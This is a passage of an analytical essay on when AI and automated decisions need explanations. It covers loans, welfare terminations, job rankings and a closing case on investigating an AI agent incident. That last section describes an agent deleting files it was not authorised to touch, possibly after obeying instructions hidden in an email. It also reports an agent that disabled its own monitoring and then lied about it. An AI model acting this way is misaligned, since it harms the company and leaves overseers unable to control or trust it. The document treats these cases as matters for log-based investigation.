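Most of these participants were members of the public judging questions that didn't affect them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) instead gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, most with diagnoses from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis alone.

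The detailed figures give only weak support to the researchers' claim that the explanations helped doctors correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time without them. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, 80% of the time rather than 75%. The researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every group, although they did find one in another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice. A third group saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the first was wrong, these radiologists still chose it at least 63% of the time.

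Professionals have some protection. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning that a patient finds convincing. A loan officer also sees many cases and can learn which kinds of advice turn out badly, if someone reports the results. But they may learn slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful language model persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Its success rate fell to roughly chance only when people were already very confident and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

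Ruth receives one letter and no feedback, and unlike a loan officer, she has to decide whether to appeal. Being too trusting leads a loan officer to approve or refuse the wrong people, and a borrower to give up on a loan she should have had. People interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) expected explanations to help by giving them grounds for an appeal or showing them that they had none.

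We can't predict from the experiments on advice how often people like Ruth would accept a refusal. The participants usually had no reason to want the AI to be wrong, whereas Ruth wants the loan and may doubt even a sound decision. She also knows things that the loan officer doesn't. Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on their own knowledge were much better at recognising wrong answers, so a persuasive letter is unlikely to convince her that she still owes money she has repaid. But she doesn't know how often people with her debts default, or whether her postcode counted against her. On those points, she is much like the participants who had only the explanation to rely on, so the findings about persuasion probably apply to her.

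Direct evidence about borrowers is scarce. Yurrita (2023) observes in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that research has mostly examined how explanations affect perceived fairness, without connecting them to people's right to contest decisions. A bank might prefer a letter that seems fair to one that reveals the bank's mistakes, because it would handle fewer appeals. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) describes a similar conflict in symptom-checking apps, whose makers want patients to trust the advice enough to follow it, while patients want to know what is wrong with them.

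### Testing explanations on readers

Before a bank releases explanations, it should find out whether readers catch more mistakes with them than without them, and what happens when an explanation is wrong. It can test loan officers on past applications where it now knows the right decision. To test borrowers, it can recruit people like its customers and give each one an imaginary borrower's papers and a refusal. Half of the refusals should be mistakes that the papers reveal, such as a refusal based on a debt that the borrower has already repaid. Participants then decide whether to appeal and on what grounds, and earn a bonus for getting it right.

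The bank should assign people at random to different versions of the letter. Suppose it gets these results:

| What participants read | Appealed a mistaken refusal | Appealed a correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal alone | 30% | 20% |
| An empty explanation | 28% | 17% |
| A faithful explanation | 50% | 22% |
| A plausible but false explanation | 15% | 14% |

The faithful explanation helps people tell mistaken refusals from correct ones, because they appeal many more of the mistaken refusals and hardly any more of the correct ones. If appeals against correct refusals had also risen by 20 points, the explanation would only have made people more inclined to appeal. The false explanation does harm, because people catch half as many mistakes with it as with no explanation.

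Whether the bank should release the explanations then depends on how often they are false for mistaken refusals, where false explanations may be more common than in other refusals. The bank can estimate this rate by altering applications and running them again. If one explanation in ten is false, people would appeal 46.5% of mistaken refusals (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 15%), well above the 30% they would appeal without an explanation. If six in ten are false, they would appeal 29%, and the bank would do better to send no explanation.

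To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the bank needs about 350 mistaken refusals in each group, each read by a different person. It should also check people's reasons for appealing, because someone who appeals over her income when the mistake is in her debts hasn't found the mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise treats locating an error as part of detecting it.

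A bank should compare how often its loan officers override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. Some test sessions should contain as few mistakes as the officers' normal work does. An officer who expects half of the recommendations to be wrong will probably read the explanations more carefully than one who has just seen 50 correct recommendations in a row.

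## Seven decisions worked through

An organisation considering whether to explain a decision can ask whether the law requires an explanation, what the explanation is for, and whether testing or checking would serve that purpose better. If an explanation still seems worthwhile, the organisation can ask whether the person receiving it could use it, and whether the organisation can produce a true one. In some cases an early answer makes the later questions unnecessary.

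### A spam filter

Suppose a filter moves a message from a garden centre into someone's spam folder. The effect is too slight for any of the laws on automated decisions to require an explanation. A "not spam" button is more useful to the recipient than an explanation, because she can open the folder and find the message herself. If she gets 20 legitimate messages a day and the filter misplaces one in 200, she will find one there about every ten days.

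Explaining each of a spam filter's decisions to the sender could do harm. Spammers who learned which phrase had counted against them would reword the message and send it again, and the filter would be worse at catching it. This is gaming, which means changing what a system measures without changing what it is meant to detect.

The verdict changes if the filter deletes messages before the recipient sees them, because the recipient can no longer check its decisions. It also changes if a large email provider blocks everything a small company sends, because the company could lose its customers. The provider should then tell the company the general reason, such as complaints from recipients, and let it appeal. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* also takes the stakes into account, and calls for much less explanation from software that sorts complaints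 for a luxury retailer than from software that sorts patients in a critical care unit.

### A scan flagged for biopsy

Suppose software marks a spot on a scan and the radiologist agrees that the patient should have a biopsy. The biopsy will show whether the software was right, so the patient has little need to know the software's reasons. Before she consents, she needs to know what the procedure involves and how often such warnings are false. The radiologist needs to know where the spot is, to take the sample from the right place and to check whether the software reacted to a flaw in the image.

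The ICO would tell the patient more. In its example of software that helps radiologists find cancer in MRI scans, it says the patient should, in all likelihood, learn why the system reached its result and who is responsible. It adds that a reliable rationale would support the medical staff's judgement, but that is a reason to give the rationale to the radiologist. The ICO also wants patients to have evidence of the system's safety and performance. This seems more useful to them than the rationale, because a patient whose cancer the software missed is unlikely to question the reasons for her all-clear.

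A fuller explanation would be warranted if doctors planned to operate without a biopsy, or if the biopsy were dangerous, as it can be for a tumour deep in the brain. The patient and her doctor would then have to weigh the software's advice without a safe way to check it.

### A loan refusal

The law often settles whether a lender must explain a refusal, but it may let the lender wait until the applicant asks. Suppose a lender in the eurozone refuses 10,000 applications a year and is considering putting reasons in every letter. All the figures here are assumptions:

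- 5% of the refusals, or 500, are wrong.
- Without reasons, 10% of those 500 people appeal. With reasons, 30% do.
- 60% of their appeals succeed.
- Each explanation costs €4.

Without reasons, 50 people appeal and 30 succeed. With reasons, 150 appeal and 90 succeed. Giving reasons therefore corrects 60 more errors for €40,000, or about €667 each.

Some explanations will mislead people. Suppose that 7% do, which is near the low end of the rates Mayne and colleagues found for language models, and that nobody who receives a misleading one appeals. Of the other 465 wrongly refused people, about 140 appeal and 84 succeed. The gain falls to about 54 corrections, at about €745 each.

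Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a wrongful refusal costs the borrower. The loss might be €200 on a shop's instalment plan, €2,000 on a car loan that she has to take out elsewhere at a higher rate, and €20,000 on a mortgage. The table varies the error rate and keeps the other assumptions, including the 7%.

| Refusals that are wrong | Extra corrections | Cost of each | Worth it at €200? | Worth it at €2,000? | Worth it at €20,000? |
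|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | €37,200 | No | No | No |
| 1% | 11 | €3,720 | No | No | Yes |
| 5% | 54 | €745 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 215 | €186 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reasons become worth sending when the error rate rises above about 19% for the instalment plan, 1.9% for the car loan and 0.19% for the mortgage. The price of a letter matters just as much. If software cut that price to 40 cents, each correction would cost about €75 at the original error rate, and reasons would be worth sending even for the instalment plan.

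The lender could instead spend the €40,000 on having staff review refusals. At €30 per review, they could re-examine 1,333 refusals, of which about 67 would be wrong. If they caught 80% of those, they would correct 53, almost as many as the letters would. But they would probably miss the error in Ruth's card balance, because the lender's own file lists it as unpaid. The letters are better for finding mistakes that only the borrower can recognise.

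### What the sum leaves out

If the law entitles an applicant to reasons, the lender must give them regardless of this calculation, even if they correct only one error in 10,000 refusals. People who think it is disrespectful to refuse to explain a serious decision would say the lender should do the same where no law requires it.

The sum also leaves out any benefit to the 9,500 people whom the lender was right to refuse. If one in 50 of them used the reasons to qualify for a loan later, that would help 190 people, more than three times as many as the corrections do. But some of the 9,500 will appeal and lose. If reasons raised their appeal rate by two percentage points, the lender would hear about 280 more appeals in total, including those from people it had wrongly refused. At €30 each, these appeals would raise the cost of a correction to about €900.

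Having to give reasons may also deter careless decisions. A lender that must state a borrower's debts in every letter has some incentive to check them first, and the sum leaves out any errors this prevents. Writing a letter doesn't change the score, so any such benefit has to come from the people who maintain the records and choose the model.

Disclosure can cost the lender money if applicants use it to game the decision. An applicant who learns that her debts are too high may pay them off, which makes her a safer borrower, or she may borrow from a cousin to clear them for a month, which doesn't. If disclosure let in 20 people who later defaulted, at a loss of €2,000 each, the total cost would double to €80,000, or about €1,490 per correction.

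Stewart thinks his limit on test queries would contain this risk. He notes that fair housing testing, in which people pose as renters to detect discrimination, has continued in the United States since 1968 despite similar worries. The comparison is loose, since a bad tenant would learn very little by posing as a renter. Stewart himself would let people test fraud detection systems only through licensed representatives. The risk also depends on what the lender discloses. Telling Ruth which income and debts it used reveals almost nothing about the model, because the figures are about her.

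The lender should therefore send every refused borrower the figures it used, the main reasons for the refusal, and a few changes that would have reversed the decision. It might explain refusals only on request if the loans were tiny and audits showed that errors were rare.

### The ending of a welfare benefit

When an agency ends a benefit, the claimant may lose something she is legally entitled to and can't replace. All three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* then tend to favour giving her reasons, because she has a lot at stake, mistakes are common and a letter costs little.

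A case in Florida shows what the letter should contain. After the pandemic, the state ended Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) for many people whose income it judged too high. In January 2026 a federal judge found the state's notices unlawfully ambiguous (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026) and ordered it to send proper ones to roughly 500,000 people (WLRN, 2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2026 (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*).

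*Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written by the claimants' lawyers, lists what each notice must include: whose cover is ending, the household size, the income counted, the eligibility category, any change of category and the income limit. Each of these facts lets a family catch a particular mistake. Suppose the limit is $3,000 a month for a household of three and $3,600 for four, and a family of four earns $3,300. If the agency overlooks the baby, it will find the family over the limit. The parents could spot the error from "household size: 3" but not from "Your income is too high", which would sound plausible to them. One mother in the case learned only after hiring a lawyer that the agency might have miscounted her household. The agency later ended her child's cover again because of the same mistake.

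Florida argued that people could get the missing details by phone or online. But its call centre blocked 54% of calls, and the judge held that the state couldn't leave people to seek out the reasons themselves (Florida Health Justice Project, *Chianne D. Fact Sheet*, 2026). The case was about letters rather than AI, but a claimant needs the same facts, without having to ask, whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

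A British case shows that checking a decision properly can matter more than explaining it well in a letter. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to look for people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. HMRC says that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payments immediately. It confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 38% of cases. In another 59%, it either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after checking payroll records. With an error rate of 59%, the loan calculation would give a cost of about €63 per correction.

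The travel records showed who had planned to leave, not who had left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by land through the Republic. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that Eve Craven lost her benefit after five days in New York.

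In a pilot, HMRC first checked for evidence that each person still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full scheme, it moved that check to the end because it thought temporary staff would find it too complicated. A letter saying "we have no record of your return" would have told Craven what to dispute, but for people with jobs, an early payroll check could have made the letter unnecessary. HMRC already knew that travel data alone couldn't show where someone lived. If it had been required to write down its evidence for each suspension, the missing check might have been harder to ignore.

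HMRC has since restored the early check, and it gives people a month to reply before it stops their payments. It has good reason to continue the scheme, which it estimates saved £60 million in its first rollout. But claimants still need an appeal route, because in the pilot they successfully appealed about 14% of the findings against them, according to The Detail.

The agency should therefore check other records first, then send the claimant the facts and the rule it relied on, and stop the payments only after she has had time to answer. Even an agency investigating organised fraud, which could keep its detection methods secret, should still tell the claimant which facts about her it used.

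### A language model's ranking of job applicants

Suppose an employer asks a language model to rank 200 applicants, and a manager interviews the top 20. The model places Amina 40th. The manager could ask it why and send her the answer, but that answer might leave out whatever mattered most. Even a faithful answer would be hard to share, because Amina's rank depends on 199 other people whose details the employer can't send her.

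The employer would do better to publish its requirements and have the model record whether each application meets them. The employer could then tell Amina that the model found no driving licence, and she could reply that the licence is on the second page of her CV. If she met every requirement but other applicants seemed stronger, the employer should say so and not ask the model to compose a more personal reason.

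The ICO would again go further and have the employer tell applicants why the system rejected them, who is responsible and whether it treated them fairly. It gives the example of a model that learns from past data to favour people from all-male schools for executive jobs. An explanation sent to one applicant probably wouldn't expose that pattern. The employer could test for it by changing the schools on a sample of CVs, and give the results to an auditor. Stewart objects that an applicant can't contest her own rejection with an average, such as a finding that the system disadvantages her group by 3%. He is right, so if the audit finds a problem, the employer should re-examine the individual rejections and explain them.

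Gaming is a bigger problem here than in lending because applicants write their own CVs. If they learn that the model rewards the phrase "led a team", many will use it. A licence is harder to fake because the employer can ask to see it, so requirements of that kind are safe to publish. If the employer finds that the model rewards particular phrases, it should correct the model.

Individual explanations matter much more if nobody reviews the ranking or if many employers use the same model. The lack of review may also give Amina a legal right to an explanation. In either case, she should be able to get a tested explanation and submit altered versions of her CV.

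### A computer-checked proof

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts every step. Nobody has lost anything, so nobody needs grounds for an appeal. An explanation of the system's reasoning might have helped confirm that the proof is correct, but the checker has already confirmed it.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement omits a requirement. Suppose an AI system writes a program for sorting lists and proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that statement. A reader has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

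Another reason mathematicians may want an explanation is to understand why the theorem is true or to use the method elsewhere. For that they need an account of the proof, which a different person or program could write. An engineer who relies on a proof about aircraft software needs to know its assumptions, because the proof may treat a sensor as always accurate when the real one sometimes fails.

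### An AI agent's unauthorised change to a company system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks. Suppose a company asks one to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of customer invoices that it wasn't authorized to delete. The company needs an explanation because the remedy depends on the cause. If the instruction was ambiguous, the company can rewrite it. If the agent had access to files it didn't need, the company can remove that access. If the agent followed instructions hidden in an email, the company needs to block such messages.

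Asking the agent is the quickest step, and its answer may suggest where to look. But the agent can be wrong about both what it did and why. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a program's monitoring and then falsely told the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The investigator therefore needs the logs more than the agent's account. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines logs as any records generated in using a system, including instructions, responses, commands, the results the tools returned, and timestamps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping logs for every component, because the fault may lie in the code that connects the model to its tools. It also recommends recording the exact version of the model, what each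 tool allowed it to do, and its chain of thought, but warns that the chain of thought isn't always faithful.

Suppose the logs show that the agent read a note saying "old invoices can go" at 14:05 and deleted the folder at 14:06. This establishes what happened but only suggests why. The investigator can copy the system, keeping the same model version, and run the task 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. If the agent deletes the folder 24 times with the note and once without it, the note was very probably the cause.

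None of this is possible if the records have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which it normally kept none. A company that notices the missing invoices three months later may be too late to retrieve those records. It should keep its own logs for longer, where the agent can't alter them.

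The investigator should get the full logs, which may contain private data. The customers need only a short account of what happened to their invoices and what the company has done about it. If the agent had deleted a temporary file on a test system and a developer had restored it within a minute, the log entry alone would be enough.

### The seven verdicts

| Decision | Is an explanation warranted? | What kind | Who receives it | What would change the verdict |
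|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | None, but a folder to check and a way to report mistakes | Nobody | Deleting messages unseen, or blocking a whole business |
| Scan flagged for biopsy | Only a limited one | The location of the spot, with error rates for the patient | The radiologist and the patient | Treatment without a biopsy, or a dangerous biopsy |
| Loan refusal | Yes | The figures used, the principal reasons and changes that would reverse the decision | The borrower | Tiny loans with very few errors, where the law allows the lender to wait for requests |
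| Ending a welfare benefit | Yes, before payments stop | The facts and the rule applied | The claimant, without having to ask | Almost nothing, though fraud detection methods can stay secret |
| Language model's ranking of job applicants | Only a limited one | Published requirements, and any that the applicant didn't meet | Applicants, with bias tests for an auditor | No human review, many employers using one model, or signs of bias |
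| Computer-checked proof | No | None, but people should read the formal statement | Nobody | A wish to understand the proof, or doubtful assumptions in practical use |
| AI agent's unauthorised change | Yes | A reconstruction from logs and reruns | The investigator, with a short account for affected customers | A harmless change that someone quickly reversed |
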